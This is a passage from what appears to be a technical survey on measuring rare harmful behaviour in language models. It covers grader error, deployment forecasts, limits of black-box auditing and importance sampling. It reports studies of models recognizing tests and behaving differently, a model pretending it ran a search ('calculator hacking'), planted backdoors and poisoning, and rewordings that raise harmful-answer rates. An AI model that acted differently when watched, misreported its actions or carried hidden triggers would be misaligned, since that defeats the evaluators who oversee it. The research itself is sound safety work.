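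OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13. Three of the six cases the challenging prompts missed concerned extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts in that category, so the prompts predicted no change, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18.

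The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations and compared them with its real replies. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's production system, and only slightly from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Outside evaluators who test a model through its API have the same problem, because the consumer product may give the model different tools and instructions.

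Rates also change after a model is released. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of that variation, but a rate measured in one week may still not hold in another.

### The smallest new problem an audit can find

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 of its conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. To work out what this rules out, they assumed that the audit notices any kind that occurs at least ten times. They also assumed that there are at most ten new kinds and divided a 5% error allowance among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A kind with rate θ occurs about 700,000 × θ times in the sample, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times falls to 0.5% when the expected number is 20. The detection floor is therefore

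θ = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

This is about seven times the limit that the rule of three gives for the same number of clean answers.

The assumption that the audit detects any behavior that occurs ten times is hard to check. The supporting evidence is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found in GPT-5.1 before release. That behavior was fairly common, and the audit might miss a subtler one no matter how often it occurred.

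### The version open to outsiders

Evaluators outside OpenAI don't have its conversation logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of chats. Its creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply.

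Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either, so the researchers also hid it from the graders. For the categories that involve deception and similar misconduct, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

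An error of this size is tolerable for many purposes. Knowing that a model encourages self-harm in 2 to 15 of every 100,000 replies tells an evaluator far more than a benchmark score alone. But 100,000 conversations are too few to measure rarer failures. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers did not test a public substitute for data from agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

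### The same request in other words

Even when the evaluator knows what users will ask for, the wording of the requests matters. Angell and colleagues took the harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment and had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each one in 25 ways. They asked for plain paraphrases, not attempts to get around safety training. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biological hazards, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. They then estimated each version's elicitation probability, p(x), with a method that requires the model's weights.

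Rewording a request changed p(x), the probability of a harmful answer, by several orders of magnitude in many cases. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of answering "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" harmfully. When the request was reworded to ask for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. For Phi-4, the worst rewording of the same request raised the chance from about 1 in a million to 19%.

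The smallest of these estimates are uncertain, and picking the worst of 25 rewrites favors those that the method happened to overestimate. But a check by plain sampling supports the main finding. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 fresh answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewrite |
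|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some rewrites shift the meaning a little. For example, a question about making someone "feel inferior" became one about how to "degrade" them. But real users vary their wording at least as much.

A benchmark that contains each request in only one wording can therefore measure the risk from that wording precisely and still miss most of the risk from the request. If Llama's chance of a harmful answer is 28% for one of the 26 wordings of the xenophobia request, and the other 25 are counted as zero, the average is 1.1%. That is more than 80,000 times the figure for the original wording, and taking more samples of the original would not reveal it. To estimate the risk from a kind of request, an evaluator has to sample wordings as well as answers and decide how common each wording is among users. Some methods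 avoid that decision by defining an artificial distribution of prompts, which makes the mathematics easier but moves the estimate further from real use.

### How a grader's errors swamp a rare failure

Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release, so they tested how well their method forecasts the graders' flags. A grader that wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies both times would make the forecast look accurate even if most flags were false.

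Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity s is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate of flags is

a = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones. A million answers would then divide as follows.

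| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |

The rate of flags is about a hundred times the true failure rate, and more than 99% of the flags are false alarms. A perfectly safe model would also get about 1,000 flags, give or take 32, so the total number of flags can't distinguish the two models.

Many graders in use are much worse than the one in this example. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader with human labels on 5,000 answers, of which 146 were harmful. The grader caught 70 of the harmful answers (48%) and wrongly flagged 233 of the 4,854 harmless ones (4.8%). *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports 3.7% false positives and 9.6% missed violations for its grader, but those are shares of all 270 answers checked. The grader wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless answers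 and missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

Graders also do worse when they don't know what to look for. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as graders on ten kinds of covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising and false claims of expertise. The grader either got a description of the specific manipulation or had to look for manipulation in general.

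| Grader | False positives, told what to look for | Missed, told what to look for | False positives, not told | Missed, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Half of the answers in this test were manipulative. If only one in 1,000 were, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct, even with the description. Newer models may grade better, but GPT-5.4 did not clearly improve on GPT-4.1.

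Manipulation is hard to define, and other harms are easier to grade. For example, the grader that Angell and colleagues used raised very few false alarms on Olmo-3-7B's answers, most of which were presumably refusals. A grader's error rates depend on the answers it grades, so an evaluator can't assume that rates measured on one set of answers hold for another.

### Correcting the rate for grader error

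An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for p, as Rogan and Gladen did for medical screening tests in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction for a model's failure rate as

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

In the example, a is 0.001009, and the formula returns the correct rate, 1 in 100,000. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so the estimate of p doubles if the evaluator's value for f is 1% too low and becomes negative if it is 1% too high.

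To learn f, the evaluator has people label a set of answers and counts how many of the harmless ones the grader flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive how the uncertainty in this step carries over to the corrected rate. With n graded answers, and with m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful answers in the hand-labeled set, the variance is approximately

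Var = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. With 10,000 hand-labeled harmless answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 35 in 100,000, or 35 times the rate itself. Estimating f to within 1% would take about ten million hand-labeled answers. Labeling that many would also turn up about 100 real failures, enough to measure p directly without the grader.

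*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantities to test whether a failure rate is below some threshold α. The test calculates the rate of flags that a failure rate of α would produce, f + (s − f)α, then lowers that figure to allow for chance and for errors in the estimates of s and f. A model passes if its rate of flags is below the lowered figure. The test rarely passes an unsafe model, but when failures are rare, it also fails most safe ones. With α at 1 in 100,000, a million graded answers and 10,000 hand-labeled harmless ones, a model that never fails would pass only about 3% of the time. The paper illustrates the method with a threshold of 25%, where it works far better.

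A newer approach, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the failure rate in the hand-labeled set and adjusts it using the difference between the flag rates in the full sample and the hand-labeled set. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found it more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the grader is poor. For failures this rare, though, a random set of 10,000 hand-labeled answers has a 90% chance of containing none, so the method would usually start from a rate of zero.

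Fiedler also shows that a grader's error rates measured on one model's answers can mislead when applied to another's. In one test, a Mistral model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus its specificity (1 − f), minus one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where a perfect grader would score 1 and a useless one 0. In a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected result identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

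### Rechecking the flagged answers

A more practical remedy for false alarms is to have people read every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 1,009 answers, which might take a few days, and would be left with the nine real failures. If the readers make no mistakes, f no longer affects the estimate. Nine confirmed failures in a million answers give a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 per million.

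This interval is for s × p, the rate of failures that the grader catches. Its lower end is also a valid lower limit on p, but its upper end isn't a valid upper limit on p, because the failures the grader missed are among the 998,991 answers that nobody has read.

When the behavior is common, reading a sample of unflagged answers helps estimate how many failures the grader misses. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a grader to find posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Human reviewers confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found six missed disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. In the example here, a sample of 361 unflagged answers would almost certainly contain no failures, and the upper limit on the rate of missed failures would still be more than 800 times the true failure rate. Reviewers would have to label about three million answers by hand to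 show that the grader misses no more than one failure per million answers.

The evaluator can instead test the grader on answers known to be harmful, such as ones written by people or by a less safe model. If the grader catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity on such answers is between 82% and 95%. Applying this figure to the target model assumes that its own failures look similar. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 of the 76 harmful answers that the grader missed had an educational or explanatory framing. A grader with good average sensitivity can therefore still miss most of a model's rare failures if they mostly take that form.

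Misses also weaken the rule of three. If the grader flags nothing in n answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

With a sensitivity of 48%, the limit roughly doubles, and with 20% it is five times as high. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on graders for AI agents that handle customer transactions, estimates a sensitivity of roughly 20% for one grader and describes a batch in which it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that zero flags can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. That is correct if the evaluator knows nothing about the grader's sensitivity, because a grader that never flags anything would also produce zero flags.

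### When the model recognizes the test

Even with the right prompts and a perfect grader, the samples may not represent deployment, because the model may recognize a test and act differently. Suppose it recognizes a share d of the test prompts and never fails on those, but fails at its usual rate μ on the rest. The evaluator will then measure

(1 − d) × μ

If d is 99%, the measured rate is a hundredth of the real one, and ruling out a given rate takes a hundred times as many clean answers. If d is 100%, no number of samples helps. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model may misbehave precisely because it takes the situation for a simulation without real consequences.

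Current models can usually tell ordinary tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It said yes for 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests, but for only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

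In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models similar questions about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The StrongREJECT requests that Angell and colleagues used were among the easy cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which classified at least 90% of them as tests whichever way the researchers asked.

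These figures show what models can do when asked, not what their reasoning covers unprompted. In 1% to 27% of alignment test samples, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that the model was being tested. The same was true in 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about how someone might be checking the model's work appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

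### Whether recognition changes behavior

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. Some of it comes from altering a model's internal activations. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that making open-weight models more or less aware of being tested in this way changed how safely they behaved, with different effects on different models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed some of the features that had become stronger in alignment training, including ones for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

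Other researchers edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes two such experiments. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all such thoughts alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its limits. An average over both kinds of thought could show almost no effect even if each kind had a large one.

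Editing the reasoning may also miss a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add a certain kind of annotation to their code more often in tests than in real use. When they regenerated the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, a gap between test and real use remained, of 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because this behavior was trained in deliberately, the result doesn't show how common it is in ordinary models. But an evaluator can't rule out test-dependent behavior just because the reasoning never mentions a test, and an evaluator with sample-only access often can't read the reasoning at all.

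In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026).

### What realistic prompts repair

Using real conversations as prompts removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested. When GPT-5.2 regenerated replies in its own ChatGPT conversations, all three measures of test recognition stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. This is a large improvement on tests that the model recognizes as tests 99% of the time.

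It was also the easiest case, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from the same model. Evaluators often have to use conversations that another model wrote. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. In WildChat, the earlier replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and questions about the news of 2023 may also be a clue that the conversation is a test.

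Agents are harder to test realistically because they need working tools. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools for coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to an agent. They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic imitation, it mistook the simulated transcript for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult resources that outside evaluators rarely have: the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

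The most serious harms are also hard to measure because a random sample of real traffic contains hardly any relevant requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The evaluator has to write them, and written requests of this kind tend to look like tests. This distorts the measurement only if the model can tell the evaluator's requests from those of real criminals. If it takes all such requests for tests, it treats both alike. An evaluator can make the two harder to tell apart by copying the style and context of real conversations, but can't copy a distinguishing feature that nobody has noticed. There are formal bounds on what any amount of sampling can reveal about a model that responds to such a feature.

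## Limits that no black-box method escapes

Suppose a model has a trigger that the evaluator doesn't know about. We can find a limit on how much the evaluator can learn from the model's answers by comparing the model with a safe one.

### Two models with the same answers

Imagine a safe model and an unsafe model that behaves exactly like it except on a hidden set of prompts, where its answers are harmful. Outside the set, the two models give every possible answer with the same probability, so repeating a prompt doesn't help to tell them apart. If a random test prompt falls in the hidden set with probability ε, the chance that m independent prompts all miss it is

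(1 − ε)^m

A model that behaves harmfully with probability ε per sample may show no harmful behavior in m samples. The evaluator's records then look the same as if they came from an otherwise identical model that never behaves harmfully, and no grader or statistical method can tell the two models apart. With ε at one in a million and m at 100,000, this happens 90.5% of the time.

The 3/n limit still holds, because after 100,000 clean answers it is 3 in 100,000, and both models' failure rates on test prompts (zero and one in a million) are below that. The danger is that users may send prompts from the hidden set far more often than the evaluator did. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

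Let δ be the probability that a prompt in deployment falls in the hidden set, and let L be how much higher the unsafe model's expected loss is on that set than elsewhere. The two models' average losses in deployment then differ by δL. If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and a harmless one has a loss of 0, a model that answers harmfully on every prompt in the set and on none outside it has L = 1.

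An evaluator who can't tell the models apart has to report the same estimate for both. The two errors add up to at least δL, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of the models. Srivastava proves a slightly weaker version for passive testing, in which the evaluator draws prompts at random from a fixed distribution:

worst-case expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof has a 4 where the simple argument gives a 2 because it uses only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two models. The table shows the bound for ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 1% and L = 1.

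| Random test prompts, m | Chance that all miss the hidden set | Lower bound on the worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.25 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 0.23 percentage points |
| 1 million | 36.8% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.00001 percentage points |

With 100,000 prompts, the worst-case error is at least 2,300 harmful answers per million, although the test will probably show none.

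If test prompts never reach the hidden set, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however many prompts the evaluator sends. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that react to signs of being tested. Good behavior in a test shows only that the model is one of the models that would behave well in that test, and some of those behave badly elsewhere. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B follow its rules when a prompt openly signaled a test, but not reliably when the signal was only implied.

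An evaluator can still catch a model that behaves well only on tests if the model sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a prompt as real use, and it misclassifies 1.1% of test prompts this way, as GPT-5.2 did in one group of tests. About 270 test prompts then give a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once.

### Choosing each prompt after seeing the last answer

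An adaptive evaluator reads each answer before choosing the next prompt, so the evaluator isn't limited to a fixed distribution of prompts. This can help a great deal, because an evaluator who thinks of a condition that might trigger harmful behavior can test it directly.

To find a limit that holds for every adaptive strategy, Srivastava considers a hidden set scattered at random over all possible prompts. Each new prompt then has the same probability ε of falling in the set, whatever the earlier answers were, as long as none of them has revealed it. The chance of finding the set in m prompts is at most mε, and the bound becomes

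worst-case expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With ε at one in a million, m at 100,000 and L at 1, this comes to 0.000000225, about 10,000 times smaller than the passive bound with δ at 1%. If the model was unsafe, an evaluator who ran no tests and reported a failure rate of zero would be off by only one in a million on average.

The adaptive bound is this small because a randomly scattered set is also rare in deployment. Whatever users ask about, their prompts fall in it with probability ε on average, so the two models' losses differ by only about εL. The theorem still implies that an evaluator can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from zero with far fewer than a million queries, however the prompts are chosen. Once m reaches 1/ε, the bound falls to zero.

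δ can be much larger than ε only if deployment prompts fall in the hidden set more often than test prompts do. This can happen because users ask about things the evaluator left out, which is a change of distribution, or because someone knows where the hidden set is and deliberately sends prompts from it.

Srivastava's computational theorem covers the deliberate case. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that *trapdoor one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. If they exist, every deployment prompt can be a trigger for a model (δ = 1), yet no evaluator with realistic computing power can distinguish that model from a safe one much better than by guessing. The theorem also requires that the evaluator be unable to compute the function in the easy direction, since that would be enough to produce triggers.

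A secret trigger would hide a harmful behavior from an evaluator who can only send prompts, even without any cryptographic assumption. If the trigger is a password of 20 random digits, a billion guesses have a 1 in 100 billion chance of finding it. Cryptography matters more when the evaluator can inspect the model's weights or has already seen some triggers.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers had already studied this threat in the case of a dishonest developer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a *backdoor*, a hidden way for anyone with a secret key to change the model's decision. It can then charge applicants to tell them which tiny changes to their applications will guarantee approval. The bank can check the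 model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but random checks will miss unexpected behavior on rare ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can add such a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is computationally infeasible. The proof relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic method for showing who wrote a message. Seeing some of the triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training by the buyer. Enough random prompts would reach the hidden set in the two-model argument, but no feasible number would find this backdoor's triggers.

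Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a backdoor in two simple kinds of neural network can stay hidden from someone who has the weights and the training data. Access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor. Neither kind of network resembles a modern language model, so the result doesn't show that a developer could hide a backdoor in one this way.

A defender who has the weights may have an easier task if they only need to recognize a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and then changes the function's output on that trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender then sees a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

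With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is far smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns from random examples what the function normally does, then checks whether its output on the suspect input fits. Rarity helps the defender here because the random examples seldom include altered outputs. But a network with billions of parameters probably has a VC dimension in the billions or higher, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for general circuits.

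### Ranking auditors by their access

If sampled answers can't settle the question, it matters how much more an auditor can learn with deeper access. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim and colleagues study this for programs that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. The auditor receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or drawn from the program's predictions, and tries to tell which. If no auditor of a given kind can tell, the program is *outcome indistinguishable* for that kind of auditor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the program.

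| Access | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|
| None | The sampled patients and their outcomes |
| Sample | Also the program's predictions for those patients |
| Query, or "oracle" | The program's prediction for any patient the auditor chooses |
| Code | The program itself |

At the first two levels, a program not much more complex than the auditors' tests can always pass them, however complicated the real world is. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, this is no longer true when auditors can query the program. They can use its answers to easier problems to check its answers to harder ones that they couldn't solve alone. In some situations, no efficient program can then pass, even though the auditors' tests are simple. Dwork and colleagues offer this as scientific support for giving auditors of risk-prediction programs query access, not just past predictions.

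Srivastava compares passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators to the theory's sample, query and code levels of access, but they correspond only loosely. A query in the theory returns a probability, so it is closer to token-probability access than to black-box access, where the evaluator can choose any prompt but sees only a sampled answer. The theory also concerns how well a program's predictions imitate reality, not whether its behavior is safe, so it doesn't establish how many samples are needed to estimate a failure rate.

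### Worst cases and ordinary models

These lower bounds concern the worst model in a class. Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The bounds also assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically outside the hidden set. In practice, training a model to respond to a trigger may slightly change its other answers, and an evaluator with a clean version for comparison might detect the change with enough samples.

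The difficulty of an audit can depend on the structure of the class of policies. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound on the number of queries needed to audit agents that make sequences of decisions, but only when many almost equally good policies differ substantially from one another and each difference is visible in only a few situations. The paper also proves that adding a certain penalty term can mitigate the problem.

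*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) further limits the cryptographic threat. A common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples labeled by a secret rule, so that the model learns to misbehave whenever the rule applies. Kaneko points out that if training on these examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn.

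Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a simple secret, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, but when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. An attacker therefore needs another way to plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, such as editing the weights or tampering with the randomness used in training, so one is very unlikely to arise by accident.

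Kaneko's result assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of labeled triggers, so it is of little use to a black-box evaluator, who still has to find a first trigger. Even a trigger as simple as a password, planted through poisoned data, can be practically impossible to guess.

### What clustering can and can't save

Failures in real models often cluster, as they did in the arithmetic templates that Kim and colleagues tested. *FailureScope* (2026) also found that the failures of 18 models on hard benchmark tasks cluster more than chance would explain. These are failures of ability, but harmful answers may cluster too. A cluster should be easier to find than the same number of isolated failures, because finding one failure helps a tester find the others nearby.

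Clustering prompts by topic doesn't by itself reduce the number of prompts needed to find the first failure. Suppose an evaluator divides all prompts into 10,000 equally common topics, and a model fails on 1% of the prompts in one topic and on none in the others. The overall failure rate is one in a million. For a 95% chance of finding a failure, the evaluator needs about 300 prompts from the bad topic. Without knowing which topic that is, they have to send 300 prompts on every topic, or 3 million, the same number as with plain sampling. If they know that the bad topic is one of 100 particular topics, they need only 30,000.

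A targeted search needs fewer samples because it uses knowledge of where to look. An adaptive search can gain some of that knowledge from near misses, such as partly harmful answers, but only if they exist. A failure triggered only by a password has none, since a guess with all but one digit correct gets the same response as any other wrong guess.

The evaluator also has to decide which prompts count as close to one another. *ProbeLLM* (2026) represents each failure as a point in a mathematical space, based on both the question and the model's output, and looks for dense regions. The paper warns that a region may mix several kinds of error or reflect a spurious correlation, so it compares failures with the nearest prompts on which the model succeeded. Those comparisons help describe failures already found, but can't rule out others elsewhere.

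An evaluator can put an upper limit on the failure rate only by assuming that all failures, or a known share of them, belong to clusters that the search would find. This follows from the two-model argument. If a second model has the same known clusters as the first, plus a set of isolated failures that the search never reaches, the search gives identical results for both models.

### The assumptions behind faster methods

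Every method that beats plain sampling using only a model's outputs adds an assumption about where failures lie. If the set of prompts that cause failures is equally likely to be anywhere, each new prompt has the same chance of being in it, whatever method chose the prompt. A method that finds some possible sets sooner must therefore find others later or never, so it helps only if the sets it finds sooner are more likely to be the real one.

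An evaluator worried about a change of distribution might make an easily stated assumption, such as that no prompt is more than 100 times as common in deployment as in the test. Under that assumption, the upper limit on the deployment failure rate after 100,000 clean answers is 3 in 1,000, which is 100 times the usual limit. A hidden set of prompts that is absent from the test but common in deployment would break the assumption, and the clean answers would not reveal this.

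Another option is to assume that failures vary smoothly. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, consider a system that fails when some score passes a threshold. They assume that the score can't change faster than a known rate as the input changes, and that it isn't too flat near the threshold. Each test then also reveals something about nearby inputs. For inputs described by d numbers, where d is at least 2, n tests can narrow the failure probability to a range with a width of at most a constant times

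n^(−1/(d−1))

The researchers prove that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions. With two numbers, the width of the range shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n error of plain sampling. With three numbers, the two rates are equal. With eleven, making the range ten times narrower takes ten billion times as many tests. The numerical representations that researchers use for text usually have hundreds of dimensions or more, so smoothness alone would save almost no tests.

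Even methods that use a model's internals need some structure to exploit. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a research program for estimating rare failures from a network's internals. The group hopes only to match sampling in the fully general case, but expects to do much better on trained networks because they have a lot of structure. In the paper's simplest example, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and about three million samples are enough to estimate its probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the events instead always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

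A wrong assumption may not show in the results. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that general-purpose methods for rare events can seriously underestimate a probability while passing the standard diagnostic checks. A method that finds one group of failures but misses a larger one can give a stable, precise estimate of the first group's probability alone.

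Arief and colleagues' remedy gives an upper bound that allows for errors in learning where the failures are, but it needs a geometric assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Roughly, a system that fails under some conditions must also fail when any of them becomes more extreme. This might hold in a driving test, where a car that crashes at one speed will usually also crash at a higher one. Prompts have no obvious order from less to more extreme.

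## Importance sampling over prompts

In importance sampling, an evaluator who has some idea of which prompts make a model fail tests those prompts more often, then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities to work on nuclear shielding around 1950. With language models, an evaluator can reweight the answers, which requires token probabilities, or the prompts, which requires only sampled answers from the model.

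### The estimator

Call the reference distribution of prompts P and the proposal distribution Q. The evaluator draws n prompts from Q, samples one answer to each, and gives prompt x the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is

μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ f_i × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

where f_i is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If Q makes a prompt 25 times as common as it is under P, each failure on that prompt counts as one twenty-fifth of a failure.

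The estimate is correct on average. Under Q, prompt x comes up with probability Q(x) and then fails with probability p(x), so the expected value of each term in the sum is

Σ_x Q(x) × p(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ_x P(x) × p(x) = μ

The evaluator chose both P and Q, so they can calculate every weight without knowing anything about the model. The model's probabilities need no correction because p(x) is the same whichever distribution the prompt came from.

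The calculation's only condition is that Q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) × p(x) is. If Q leaves out some failing prompts, the estimate omits their share of the failure rate. The evaluator doesn't know which prompts fail, so the safe choice is a Q that can produce every prompt P can.

The variance of the estimate is

Var = (E_P[p(x) × w(x)] − μ²) / n

Under plain sampling every weight is 1, and the variance is the usual μ(1 − μ)/n. A good proposal makes the prompts behind most failures much more common, so those failures get weights well below 1. But the probabilities in Q have to add up to 1, so other prompts become rarer and any failures among them get weights above 1.

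If each prompt either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal is

Q*(x) = P(x) × p(x) / μ

When each prompt always gets the same answer, the ideal proposal Q samples only failing prompts, in proportion to their probability under P. Every draw then fails and has a weight of exactly μ, the overall failure rate, so a single answer gives the right rate. Building this proposal requires already knowing μ and every failing prompt, but practical methods can try to approximate it. When answers are random, the variance is lowest if Q(x) is instead proportional to P(x) × √p(x), where p(x) is the probability that prompt x produces a failure.

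The reduction in variance depends on how much p(x) varies between prompts. If one prompt in a thousand fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the best proposal reduces the variance by a factor of about 1,100. If every prompt has the same small chance of failing, the best proposal is P itself, so importance sampling over prompts doesn't reduce the variance.

### Learning a proposal from failures

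The *cross-entropy method* learns Q from the failures it finds. It works most easily when prompts come from a template with slots, such as a name, a number and a place, and Q chooses the value for each slot separately. The steps are:

1. Start with Q equal to P.
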